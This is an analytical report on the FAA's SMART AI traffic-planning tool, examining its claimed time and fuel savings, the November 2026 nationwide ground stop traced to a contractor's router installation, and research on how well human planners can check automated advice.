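It isn't entirely clear where the 180 flights were. Pope places them all in the Washington area, while Ryan's account of the announcement doesn't tie the total to a region. The FAA's examples of SMART's work include a flight from Tampa to Dallas, far from Washington. Delta's figures also make Pope's version hard to accept. The airline said that 29 of its flights took SMART reroutes around weather in Atlanta on 4 November alone, and Hurt gives a national total of more than 200, probably from a few days after the expansion. If Washington had 180 reroutes, adding Delta's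 29 would bring the total to 209, leaving almost none for other airlines, other days in Atlanta or the whole of Florida.

So the 180 reroutes probably include the 29 Atlanta flights, in which case one airline on one day accounts for about a sixth of them. Without those flights, SMART averaged only about three reroutes a day. The ten-minute average is also less reliable than an average of 180 independent flights, because the 29 flights avoided the same storm and would all have benefited if SMART's forecast of it was unusually good.

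The savings may also have varied widely around the average. Rebecca Guy, the FAA's chief technology officer, told Hurt that one reroute saved an hour, and the Tampa flight saved 42 minutes. If 20 of the 180 flights saved 40 minutes each, the other 160 saved just over six minutes on average.

The figures for time and fuel don't quite match. A Boeing 737 burns about 130 gallons in ten minutes, not 80. This may be because many flights at Reagan National use regional jets, which burn less. Alternatively, some of the time saved could be time spent waiting on the ground, when engines burn much less, though Guy described it as flight time.

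### Ten minutes compared with what?

As in Alaska's trial of Flyways, one side of the comparison has to be an estimate, and the choice of estimate can completely change the answer. Suppose the Miami flight takes 120 minutes on its filed route up the coast, but a storm is coming and SMART recommends a route through the neighboring sector that takes 126 minutes.

| What the flight would otherwise have done | Minutes from scheduled departure to landing | Minutes saved by SMART's route |
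|---|---|---|
| Flown the filed route on time | 120 | –6 |
| Waited 15 minutes, then flown the filed route | 135 | 9 |
| Flown a standard detour around the closed airspace | 136 | 10 |

In the first comparison, the reroute looks like a mistake, and it would be one if the storm missed the coast. In the second, the flight arrives nine minutes earlier but burns more fuel because it spends six more minutes in the air. The airline saves both time and fuel by a similar margin only in the third.

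Guy's explanation of the savings suggests that the FAA used something like the third. She told Hurt that the agency has better weather information, so flights can now use airspace that the older system would often have ruled out. The ten minutes would then be the length of the detour that each flight avoided. This comparison is reasonable if the airspace would have stayed closed until the flight had passed, but sometimes it would have opened sooner, because storms move, planners reopen routes, and controllers often offer pilots a shortcut when they see a gap. If half the rerouted flights would have received an equally good shortcut anyway, the true average saving is five minutes.

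Neither Ryan nor Pope reports whether the FAA timed the rerouted flights or relied on SMART's predictions of how long they would take. Predictions would probably exaggerate the benefit because of the optimizer's curse. If ten possible routes for a flight would all take the same time, but the program's estimates had random errors with a standard deviation of five minutes, the best-looking route would seem nearly eight minutes faster than the average one. A program with no ability to find better routes could therefore report savings close to what the FAA has announced.

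SMART is presumably better than that. But its reported saving is almost double the 5.3 minutes that Alaska reported for Flyways. Three things could explain the gap, alone or together. The FAA can reopen airspace, which an airline can't, so it may have larger savings available. Its specialists may have picked the flights with the most to gain. The FAA may also have chosen a comparison that makes the saving look larger.

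### The flights that the average leaves out

The announced average covers flights that took a new route and leaves out rejected recommendations. In the Atlanta area on 4 November, facilities turned down eight of 58 recommendations, or 14%. Alaska's dispatchers turned down two-thirds of the suggestions from Flyways, but the two rates aren't directly comparable, because the dispatchers saw every suggestion, while FAA specialists remove some of SMART's before a local facility sees them. A rejected recommendation doesn't delay anyone, but it takes up staff time, and the reasons for rejecting it would show where the software goes wrong.

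Reroutes that turned out badly matter more. Some flights that took SMART's advice must have been slower than they would have been without it, since weather forecasts are sometimes wrong. An average over all rerouted flights would include these losses, but a count of flights that SMART "helped" might leave them out. If 180 flights saved ten minutes each and another 40 lost ten minutes each, the average saving for all 220 would be 6.4 minutes.

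The FAA's measure also excludes every flight that kept its original route, which could make SMART look either better or worse than it is. In the Jacksonville example, holding flights on the ground added 90 minutes of delay in total, while rerouting two and holding two added 42. If the two rerouted flights would otherwise have waited 15 minutes each, a six-minute detour saves each of them nine minutes, so a measure based on rerouted flights counts only 18 of the 48 minutes saved. The other 30 minutes are saved by two flights due in the next quarter hour, which no longer have to make room for the ones that waited.

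But if the neighboring sector turns out to be full, the Miami flight takes a place that another flight needed. The Miami flight still appears in the statistics as a success, while the flight it displaced appears as an ordinary delay with no connection to SMART.

With 3.6 reroutes a day across the country, these side effects were probably small in total, but they could be considerable in Atlanta on a day with 50 reroutes. They are also the main reason for the FAA to have its own tool, since Flyways already finds shorter routes for individual flights. The early figures show SMART doing roughly the same, but not yet whether it can reduce total delay when many airlines compete for the same airspace.

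### Would anyone have found these routes without SMART?

Delta's dispatchers may already have seen some of the same gaps in the weather, because their airline works with the same software company. But a dispatcher can't send a flight through airspace that the FAA has restricted, however clear it looks. SMART may therefore have helped mainly by getting the FAA and the airline to agree on a route that both could have found. This would be a real benefit, and it fits the FAA's complaint that the two sides plan from different data. Some of the credit would then belong to sharing weather data, which doesn't necessarily require AI recommendations.

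The FAA also assigned a team of specialists to look for better routes. Traffic managers normally have many other duties, and a few experienced people with a good weather display and a telephone might well find four improvements a day among thousands of flights, so some of the 30 hours may be due to the extra attention rather than the software. To measure SMART's contribution, the FAA would need to know what the same team could achieve without it.

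### A trial that could answer this

The FAA could find out fairly quickly whether the reported ten-minute savings are real. Each time the specialists approved a recommendation, a computer would decide at random whether to send it on or hold it back. Flights whose recommendations were held back would get the FAA's normal service, which might include a shortcut that somebody found without SMART. The agency would then compare how long the flights in each group took relative to their original plans. Because the choice is random, flights with the most to gain would be equally likely to have their recommendations sent or held back.

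This wouldn't take many flights. If the length of a trip in bad weather typically varies from its plan by about 15 minutes, about 35 flights in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a true ten-minute saving. SMART produced nearly that many recommendations for the Atlanta area in one day. The FAA would need to spread the trial over a good number of storms, since flights that avoid the same storm have similar results, but the trial could still finish within a season.

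Such a trial would miss the effects on other flights. To measure those, the FAA could use SMART only on whole days chosen at random the evening before, and compare total delay across the country on days with and without it. The FAA would have to decide beforehand how to count cancellations. A cancelled flight has no arrival time and therefore no delay, so a tool that led to more cancellations could appear to improve punctuality. This was one of the airlines' fears.

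On the "off" days, SMART could keep running with its recommendations hidden from planners. This would also give the FAA a better way to check the forecasts. Planners can't act on a prediction they can't see, so the FAA could compare it with what happens under ordinary management.

Delay varies so much with the weather that a reduction is hard to detect. If the daily total, which averaged about 63,000 minutes in 2025, typically varies by 40,000 minutes, the FAA would need about 1,300 days, or three and a half years, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction. If adjusting for each day's weather and traffic halved the unexplained variation, about 320 days would be enough, and the trial would include a full summer. Detecting a 1% reduction would take 100 times as long, so a benefit that small could be worth having but impossible to prove this way. The 36 minutes a day that SMART saved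 in its first seven weeks is far too small a reduction for such a trial to detect.

The FAA could have used the gradual rollout for a cheaper test of SMART, adding the remaining centers a few at a time in random order and comparing those that had the tool with those still waiting. Kavi and Demirjian described the phased introduction as a chance for the administration to assess how well the technology works. The agency gave up this comparison when it extended SMART to every center at once. It could still test the tool by withholding recommendations at random or switching it off on some days.

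### The 90-day evaluation

Before the launch, Bedford said a 90-day test would precede any wider rollout, according to Raw Story. Ninety days from 21 September is 20 December, which fits his statement in May that SMART would be operational before the end of the year.

The FAA expanded SMART before the 90-day evaluation was due to end. It had added Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami by the end of October, at most 40 days after the launch, and it announced the national expansion on day 50. In a letter dated 9 October, the lawmakers who wanted a pause had asked for details of the evaluation and for the standards SMART would have to meet before nationwide deployment. Ryan reported that the November announcement did not address their questions about testing and training.

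Bedford's statement was about what would happen before a wider rollout, and extending a tool from one region to the whole country is a wider rollout in the ordinary sense. The FAA could still regard the expansion as part of the test, because SMART only gives advice and managers can ignore it. In June an agency official described the first stage as "operational validation", which could take place at 22 centers as well as at one. The agency might also have been satisfied with what it saw in Washington.

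At 3.6 flights a day, the missing 40 days would have added 144 reroutes in and around Washington, with the same uncertainty about the comparison. The FAA probably learned more from one stormy day in Atlanta than it would have from those reroutes. But the full 90 days would have included the Thanksgiving rush and perhaps the first winter storms before other regions started to use the tool. Snow and ice reduce capacity differently from thunderstorms. They close runways and slow the de-icing of aircraft, and a better route doesn't help much with either.

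The lack of a published standard for expanding SMART is a bigger problem than the missed date. Before the launch, the FAA could have committed to expanding the tool only if, for example, rerouted flights saved a measured average of at least five minutes and the number of overloaded sectors didn't rise. Without such a standard, the FAA can go ahead after almost any result, and outsiders can't tell whether SMART passed a test or was only demonstrated.

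### Since the expansion

In November, Guy told Hurt that there had been more than 200 reroutes, with the same average savings as before, about 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That total probably includes only the first few days of national use. During those days, on 13 November, the FAA briefly stopped departures nationwide, but officials said SMART did not cause the stop.

Thanksgiving, on 26 November, was the first major holiday with SMART available at all 22 centers. The figures from the FAA and Delta appear to predate it, so they don't show how the tool performed in holiday traffic. Even a smooth holiday would be weak evidence that SMART works, because a few days' weather can easily make more difference than any planning software. More informative evidence would be what SMART recommended on the worst day of that week, how many of those recommendations the centers and airlines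 accepted, and how long the flights took.

Comparisons with the previous fall would be even worse. During the government shutdown, which lasted from 1 October to 12 November 2025, the FAA ordered flight cuts at 40 major airports. Except for its first ten days, SMART's initial period covers the same dates on which the shutdown was disrupting traffic a year earlier, so delays in those weeks should be lower in 2026 whether or not SMART works.

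The Department of Transportation's punctuality statistics have a similar limitation. In its fact sheet, the FAA promises better on-time performance and faster recovery from storms, and the department will eventually publish figures covering the trial at the three Washington airports. But even if each of the 180 reroutes had made a late flight at those airports punctual, the share of flights on time would have risen by less than 0.2 percentage points. Ordinary month-to-month changes in the weather affect that share much more.

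## The nationwide ground stop three days later

On Friday 13 November 2026, three days after the FAA announced SMART's national expansion, radar and radio links became unreliable at most of the country's en route centers. The agency halted departures nationwide for more than four hours. The findings published since then point to a contractor's work on the telecommunications network rather than to SMART, which had come under suspicion because of the timing.

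### From 3:30 to 8:15 p.m.

The trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern. The FAA first reported only communication problems at several en route centers. It ordered the ground stop at 3:54 p.m., according to ABC News' *Nationwide ground stop lifted after more than 4 hours* (2026), and let departures resume at 8:15 p.m., four hours and 21 minutes later. Reports of a five-hour stop seem to count from the first technical problem. Medical, law enforcement and military flights could still leave, as could critical cargo. No matter how good its route was, the imaginary evening flight from Miami to Reagan National would have waited at the gate until at least 8:15 p.m.

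About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began, and all landed safely. At least 827 flights had diverted to other airports by 7:05 p.m., according to figures from the aviation data company Cirium reported in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026).

Airlines and other operators canceled about 12,462 flights that day, roughly a quarter of a normal day's traffic, although the ground stop didn't directly cause all of the cancellations. Delays and cancellations continued for three days. In total, the episode disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers, according to Reuters' *L3Harris blames router ‘incompatibility’ in US ground stop* (2026).

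### What controllers lost

A controller at an en route center may be hundreds of miles from the aircraft. The FAA's network carries the controller's voice to an antenna within range of the flight and brings back the pilot's reply. The routers at issue help direct these radio signals, according to CP24's *Cause of U.S. FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified* (2026). The network also brings in data from distant radars.

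On 13 November both kinds of link became unstable at 17 of the 22 en route centers, and the trouble spread to several TRACONs. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working, so controllers could still talk to aircraft and track them, according to Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026).

Even intermittent faults are dangerous. Two aircraft flying toward each other, each at 480 knots, close a gap of five nautical miles in under 20 seconds. A controller who can't be sure a pilot will hear the next instruction has to leave much more room between aircraft, so each sector can hold fewer of them. Halting departures was a quick way to reduce traffic. Most domestic flights take less than three hours, so most of the 3,500 aircraft had probably landed by seven.

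The usual backups gave limited protection. ERAM's second channel doesn't help if the radar data is already bad when it arrives. The faults also sometimes affected both the network's primary and backup lines, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). A backup line helps when a cable is cut, but a flood of messages can reach both lines.

### A router in Arkansas

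At a White House briefing that evening, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed old switches and routers that had become overloaded with data, but said officials were still working out what had gone wrong. CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) cites sources who gave a different account, in which a network update led to a reboot, a crash and then the outage.

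Later findings support parts of both accounts. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, had been installing a new router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford described the work to a House subcommittee on 1 December, according to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). A technician first tried to install it on 21 October and failed. On the second attempt, on 13 November, a fault in the main fiber optic line kept the router from being set up properly. The technician didn't know about the fault and forced the change through. This started a cascade on a backup copper line, and signals flooded the network.

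The FAA counted about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, or 200 to 250 a second. A modern office network could probably handle that, but much of the FAA's network still uses time-division multiplexing (TDM), an old method that gives each connection a fixed, recurring slot on a line. Newer networks split information into packets that share the line, and the FAA has to connect the two kinds while it replaces the older kind.

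As one of its repairs, the FAA disabled the broadcast function on the routers where the problem began and, as a precaution, on about 60 similar ones. A broadcast message goes to many devices at once, which may explain how trouble at a remote site could reach 17 centers. If each of 250 attempts a second went to 100 devices, for example, the network would have to deliver 25,000 messages a second.

Bedford's account of the forced installation is probably incomplete, because excess traffic also came from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. The network stabilized only after L3Harris blocked both sites. MPR News also reports that a router installed in Texas a few weeks earlier had not worked properly.

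The contractor's explanation could apply to both places. On 30 November, L3Harris (2026) blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. It said a recent change from copper to fiber on one circuit had made the problem worse. It also said it had taken immediate steps to prevent a repeat and had asked the router's manufacturer to change the software.

L3Harris didn't name the manufacturer. The FAA has been replacing 20-year-old Cisco routers with equipment from Juniper, which belongs to HPE. Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, quotes HPE as saying that its device "performed exactly as it was configured and did not fail". HPE also said it doesn't make the router that needs the software change, which suggests that Cisco does. Cisco has refused to comment.

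HPE and L3Harris could both be right, since two devices can each work as designed and still fail when connected to each other. The government said installing 68 similar Juniper devices had caused no problems. Bedford told the committee that three elements had to combine at exactly the same time to produce the flood, and called the weakness a "design flaw". If he is right, testing each device separately would not have found the flaw.

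### Old equipment and new work

In its mid-November statement, the FAA blamed the old TDM network, not its modernization efforts. This seems only partly right. The old equipment couldn't handle the flood, but the flood began while a contractor was installing a new router as part of the modernization. So the CBS sources were right that a change to the network came first. Neither the FAA's statement nor L3Harris's mentions the reboot or crash that those sources described.

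Officials had a reason to emphasize the age of the equipment, because the administration was seeking money to upgrade air traffic control. Its request was $30 billion days before the ground stop, and it raised that to $50 billion afterward. Newer equipment might well have survived the flood, but upgrading requires more installations like the one in El Dorado. Bedford said that technicians had completed 3,700 conversions from copper to fiber and had 1,500 left. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) gives a matching figure from L3Harris, which said it had finished more than 70% of the planned move. Installation of the Juniper routers has been on hold since 17 November.

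### The suspicion of SMART

The case against SMART was that the ground stop came three days after the FAA extended the tool to all 22 centers, 17 of which had trouble that day. Nationwide ground stops are rare, with three in the past 25 years, so a random three-day period has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing one.

The timing is weaker evidence against SMART than it seems. Technicians change the FAA's systems all the time, so almost any failure will come soon after several changes, and people will notice the one that was in the news. The El Dorado router fits the timing much better than SMART does. The flood began not long after the technician turned the router on, and it ended when L3Harris blocked that site and Amarillo.

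On the first evening, Duffy said there was "no possible way" that SMART had played a part, because it isn't connected to STARS or ERAM. He was probably right, but his reason doesn't rule SMART out. The failure was in the network that supplies those systems with data, and software with no link to either system could in principle overload that network. Duffy also spoke before anyone had established the cause.

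In its later statement, the FAA also calls SMART a data aggregator that does not feed the air traffic control system, but it doesn't say whether the two share any communication lines. They may share some, since part of the position data SMART needs comes from radars like the ones whose feeds became unstable. If SMART only receives copies of the data, it could not have caused the outage, though the outage could have made its forecasts worse. The FAA doesn't explain in the statement how SMART's data travels or whether the tool can send anything back over the same network.

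ASI was more direct. Ortutay and Funk reported that it ruled out SMART, its other products and "our integration with FAA and ATC". ASI has an obvious interest in that answer, as do Duffy and Bedford, who had promoted the tool.

L3Harris, by contrast, would have had good reason to say so if another company's AI software had flooded the network. It has a contract worth $1.7 billion, and potentially $3.5 billion, to upgrade the FAA's telecommunications, and Bedford told Congress that the agency would supervise it more closely. But L3Harris traced the problem to routers in the network it runs. This finding is better evidence than any of the denials, although the FAA had not independently confirmed it when L3Harris published it.

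Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said that investigators had found no evidence of a cyberattack or interference by AI. But he said this on the first evening, while the investigation was still under way, and his statement came from the same administration as Duffy's denial.

None of these findings comes from an independent investigator with access to the network's records. Such an investigator could check whether traffic on the affected lines rose after 10 November and whether any of the connection attempts came from equipment that SMART uses. That equipment is an unlikely source because SMART's specialists work near Washington and its software runs in the cloud, while the excess traffic came from a radio site in Arkansas and a radar site in Texas.

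### The January 2023 stop

The previous nationwide stop, in January 2023, followed the failure of the system that distributes NOTAMs, notices that warn pilots about hazards such as closed runways. Pilots couldn't get these notices before departure. The 2026 failure was more serious because it affected controllers' contact with aircraft already in flight. It also led to the longest nationwide stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

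The causes were similar, though. In 2023, contract workers deleted critical files, and in 2026 a contractor's technician forced through an installation. Both failures prompted fears of a cyberattack, but both involved ordinary work on an important system. Bedford also mentioned a similar outage in November 2010.

This history matters for the rest of ASI's contract because planners will depend on FMDS more heavily than on SMART, and each of FMDS's frequent updates could introduce a similar mistake. The new software may be more likely to stop traffic because of an installation error that nobody can quickly undo than because of a bad recommendation from its AI.

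### Where planning could have helped

SMART could not have prevented the stop, because none of its known inputs would have revealed a faulty fiber line in Arkansas. Better routes would not have helped once radio and radar became unreliable, because controllers still had to be able to reach the pilots flying them.

Equipment failures account for only 1% of the delay minutes in IATA's study, but one large failure can outweigh many small savings. If the disruption had delayed each of the 18,000 flights by ten minutes, the total would have been 3,000 hours, 100 times what SMART saved in its first seven weeks. The actual loss was much larger, because thousands of those flights never left.

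Planning became useful again at 8:15 p.m. Suppose an airport can handle 40 departures an hour and has 150 flights waiting, with another 25 due to leave each hour. The backlog would shrink by 15 flights an hour and take ten hours to clear, so airlines would have to cancel many flights. A planning tool could show them early which flights had no realistic chance of leaving that night. It could also warn the Command Center if too many of the remaining flights were heading for the same sectors.

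Neither the FAA's statement nor Ryan's report mentions planners using SMART for any of this. It would have been a difficult first test because SMART relies on schedules, and by that evening many aircraft and crews were in the wrong places. Its developers also had little experience with such a night, since the only other nationwide stop since 2001 happened on a January morning and for a different reason.

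Forecasting could not settle some of the decisions. Duffy said that during the restart, charter flights carrying 60 to 100 passengers would have priority over smaller aircraft. A program could calculate how much delay that rule would cause, but officials had to decide whether it was fair.

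## Controllers and traffic managers: can people check the tool's advice?

The FAA argues that SMART is safe mainly because people review every recommendation before it changes a flight. Planners who see a recommendation hours ahead can probably catch many of its mistakes. But decades of experiments show that people tend to stop checking a tool that is usually right. The FAA has published little about how it prepared its staff to check SMART's recommendations.

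### What a useful check needs

In the Jacksonville example, SMART recommends at noon that the evening flight from Miami detour through the neighboring sector. To catch a mistake in that advice, a traffic manager needs time to check it, information that SMART lacks, practice judging the tool, and real freedom to refuse.

A traffic manager has several hours to check a recommendation before the flight leaves, but recommendations arrive in bunches because storms affect many flights at once. Atlanta-area facilities received 58 on 4 November. If the bad weather lasted six hours, that was about one every six minutes. If each check took ten minutes, checking them all would have taken nearly ten hours of staff time. Several facilities shared the work, but their traffic managers also had to deal with the storm.

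Extra time doesn't help a manager much without something to compare SMART's forecast with. The manager might call the neighboring center and learn that its controllers are already busy, or check a second weather forecast that puts the storm elsewhere. The FAA's *SMART One Pager* lists better "situational awareness" for controllers among the tool's benefits. A clear picture of the traffic helps people notice advice that makes no sense, but it can also make a wrong forecast look convincing.

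Local facilities can refuse SMART's recommendations, and those around Atlanta turned down eight of the 58. The limits of that freedom are less clear. In a letter of 9 October, published by Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office (2026), the lawmakers who wanted a pause asked how much weight staff should give SMART's advice, whether staff can override a recommendation after their facility's leadership has accepted it, and whether anyone records the override.

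Social pressure may matter as much as the formal rule. A manager is easier to blame for an hour's delay after refusing a detour than for an overloaded sector after accepting one, because people can also blame the software for the overload. The FAA's leaders have promoted SMART heavily, so some managers may find it easier to accept a doubtful recommendation than to explain a refusal.

### The evidence on automation bias

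Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. The lawmakers cited the classic review of it, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). The bias can cause errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice even though other information contradicts it.

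Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts make both kinds of error, and that neither training, instructions, nor working in a team prevents them. They attributed the errors mainly to attention, since people with several things to do pay less attention to the part that a machine seems to be handling. Some people in the experiments looked at the information that contradicted the machine and still followed its advice.

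Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh showed in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993) that people catch fewer of an automated system's misses when they have other tasks to do. Volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while a program monitored the engine gauges and missed some faults. They caught about a third of the missed faults when the program's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. Volunteers who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all of them.

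The FAA's specialists near Washington are probably closer to the volunteers who had one job, because reviewing recommendations is a large part of theirs, while a traffic manager in Jacksonville on a stormy afternoon is closer to the volunteers who had three. Mike O'Donnell, the former FAA official, told Ortutay and Funk that people shouldn't trust AI too much until it has proven itself "time and time again". This is sensible advice about when to adopt a tool, but because of the effect of constant reliability, people are most likely to stop checking a tool that has already proven itself.

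Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both types of error in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They gave students a simulated flying task with gauges that were always right. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of a set of important events, while students whose aid failed to mention those events responded correctly to 59%. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students took that action about 65% of the time.

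The same researchers repeated the test in 2000 with pairs of people, who made these errors as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission.

The result for pairs matters because three groups of FAA staff review each SMART recommendation. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 recommendations are bad, and each group catches half of those it sees. If the groups' mistakes are independent, five bad recommendations get through. If all three groups trust the same forecast and miss the same errors, 20 get through, as many as with a single group. The real figure is probably in between.

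Professional controllers show a similar pattern. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, had controllers handle busy simulated traffic with an aid that warned them of conflicts between aircraft. The aid improved their performance when it worked, but when it missed a conflict, they were worse at detecting it than they were without any aid.

Recent research on AI advice comes mostly from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some suggestions wrong.

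| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made a large difference when the advice was wrong but little when it was right. Even so, the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. If traffic managers are similar, the FAA should want its most experienced ones to review SMART's advice, but they are also the people a busy facility can least spare.

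In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors who had taken 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model and were free to ignore that advice. Half received correct advice throughout and scored about 85%. The others received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases and scored about 73%. If the whole difference came from those three cases, the errors lowered scores on them by about 23 percentage points.

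The experiment was small, and a paragraph of medical reasoning may persuade people in ways that a line on a map doesn't. But the result suggests that a general course on the limits of AI would not be enough preparation for SMART.

### Ignoring good advice

People can also trust a tool too little, usually after it has given many false alarms. In August 1997, a Korean Air jet hit a hill on its approach to Guam, and 228 people died. The FAA had a system on the island that could have warned controllers that the aircraft was too low, but the agency had deliberately restricted it because it gave so many nuisance alarms.

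False alarms don't always have this effect. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues examined 495 alerts warning controllers at US en route centers that two aircraft might come too close. About 45% were false. Controllers at centers with more false alerts failed to respond to more alerts overall, but the researchers found no sign that they ignored true ones or reacted to them more slowly. The controllers had often begun to fix the problem before the alert.

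They could do this because they could see the aircraft on their own screens and quickly tell whether an alert was real. Traffic managers can't check a six o'clock forecast this way at noon. They may have to judge SMART by how its past warnings turned out, which can be misleading even if every forecast was as good as possible.

In the Jacksonville example, the storm had a 25% chance of hitting the sector, and the cheapest plan was to reroute two flights and hold none. A manager who follows this good advice every day will find the reroutes unnecessary about three times out of four, and after a few weeks may start rejecting it. SMART could reduce this problem by showing the probability beside each recommendation, and the FAA could show managers how often storms arrived after forecasts of 25%.

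According to Travel Tomorrow, Duffy said in April that the tool would warn of conflicts between aircraft two hours ahead. Such warnings would have made false alarms much worse. An aircraft at cruising speed covers the required five nautical miles of separation in under 40 seconds. Its predicted position two hours ahead is quite likely to be wrong by a minute, in which case the predicted conflict may never happen. Such errors affect warnings about sector congestion much less, because a flight that arrives a minute late usually still counts in the same quarter hour.

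Experts also reject good advice because they would have done something else. In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2016) showed 16 professional controllers solutions to traffic conflicts, presented as a computer's. Some were the controllers' own earlier solutions, disguised. The controllers accepted their own solutions more often than the others, but still rejected about a quarter of them.

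Managers at the Atlanta facilities refused 14% of SMART's recommendations, but that figure doesn't show whether the advice was good or whether the managers checked it well. The eight routes they refused may have been bad, or they may have been good while the managers accepted some bad ones. The FAA would need to know how the refused routes would have worked, which it could estimate afterward from that day's weather and traffic.

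Adding a human check can make decisions worse on average. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI to begin with, probably because they could tell when to overrule it. Traffic managers may be better than SMART at judging their own sectors and worse at predicting traffic across the country. The review will work best if each group checks the advice it knows enough to judge.

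### Planners with hours, controllers with seconds

Most of this research tested people who were watching a system and had to react quickly, so the results apply more directly to a controller with a collision warning than to a planner with a forecast. SMART doesn't give controllers collision warnings, so the experiment by Metzger and Parasuraman is not evidence that SMART will make controllers miss conflicts. Controllers could still trust SMART too much, by assuming that it has kept traffic within their sector's limit and being slow to ask for help when it hasn't.

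Planners have more time than controllers, which removes some of the danger. They can call another facility, wait for the next forecast or ask a colleague who hasn't seen the recommendation. They can also reverse many decisions, for example by releasing a flight they were going to hold. A controller with two aircraft 20 seconds from losing separation can't do any of this.

In one respect, though, planners have a harder job than the people in the experiments. The students had gauges that were always right, and many still didn't use them properly. A planner at noon has no such gauge for where a storm will be at six. The medical studies are a closer match, because the doctors weren't responding to alarms and had to weigh uncertain evidence. The doctors still often followed wrong advice, so having more time probably won't fully protect planners from doing the same.

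Direct evidence about traffic managers is scarce. Michael McCormick, a former FAA airspace manager, told Ortutay and Funk that no other country has a working AI tool like SMART, though EUROCONTROL is testing one. Alaska's dispatchers had time to decide and turned down two-thirds of the suggestions from Flyways. That is encouraging, but they were judging routes only for their own airline.

The FAA could test how well its own traffic managers catch bad advice. It could show them recommendations from past storms, with a few altered to send flights into full sectors, and count how many of the altered ones they catch. If 30 managers each judged 20 recommendations, including four altered ones, they would have 120 chances in total to catch bad advice. The test would involve no real flights and could also serve as training.

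### NATCA and the staff who have to use SMART

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA) represents about 14,000 controllers, including roughly 3,000 trainees. The union told Daleo it had no role in designing, testing or introducing SMART, though it has not treated the tool as a threat to aircraft separation.

NATCA has long argued for a place in such projects. It told the Senate that the NextGen program's success depended on collaboration and that the FAA was prohibiting any meaningful amount of it. In later testimony, NATCA again asked to remain a partner in technology and modernization work.

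A seat on every project gives the union influence over jobs and working conditions, but the union also has a practical argument for having one. Controllers know which routes pilots refuse in rough weather and which sector becomes difficult when arrivals change runways. ASI's developers could learn some of this from data, but asking controllers would be quicker. Controllers who have helped to test a tool also know where it fails, so they are better able to notice when it does.

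Reports about notice and training are troubling but secondhand. The lawmakers wrote on 9 October that, according to several sources, front-line safety workers learned of the launch a few days ahead or not at all. Four days later, in their request for an audit, House Democrats wrote that this workforce had "limited training and information". Neither group named its sources or said how many people had gone without training. Still, the claims fit the airlines' uncertainty about training just before the launch.

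The FAA responds that SMART leaves decisions with people and "cannot be used to replace the critical role air traffic controllers play" (BigGo Finance, *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers*, 2026). This addresses the fear that a computer will direct aircraft, but not the complaint about training. The right to reject the tool's advice is of limited use to people who haven't learned when to reject it.

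How much training people need depends on their job. A sector controller who gives a pilot a new route does the same thing whether a colleague or SMART suggested it, so a short briefing may be enough. The traffic managers who accept or refuse the recommendation need much more training. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 24 November that House Democrats were still asking for details of staff training, two weeks after the national expansion.

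People seem to check a tool's advice more carefully after seeing it fail than after only being warned that it can. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained engineering students to run a simulated life-support system with a computer that diagnosed faults. Students who saw the computer make mistakes during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though not completely. A good SMART course would therefore include storms that the software got wrong. The seven weeks around Washington, mostly outside the thunderstorm season, may not have provided many examples.

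Staff also need to keep their skill at planning without SMART. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one growth that could become cancer fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterward. The study wasn't a randomized experiment, so something else may have caused part of the fall. But traffic managers who rarely plan reroutes themselves could similarly lose practice, and they would need that skill to judge SMART's advice and to plan without it during a failure.

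### Too few controllers

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (December 2025), counted 13,164 US air traffic controllers at the end of fiscal 2025. That is about 6% fewer than in 2015, while the number of flights using the system rose by about 10%, so there are roughly 17% more flights per controller. The FAA's higher figure of 14,264 for fiscal 2024 probably reflects a different way of counting trainees.

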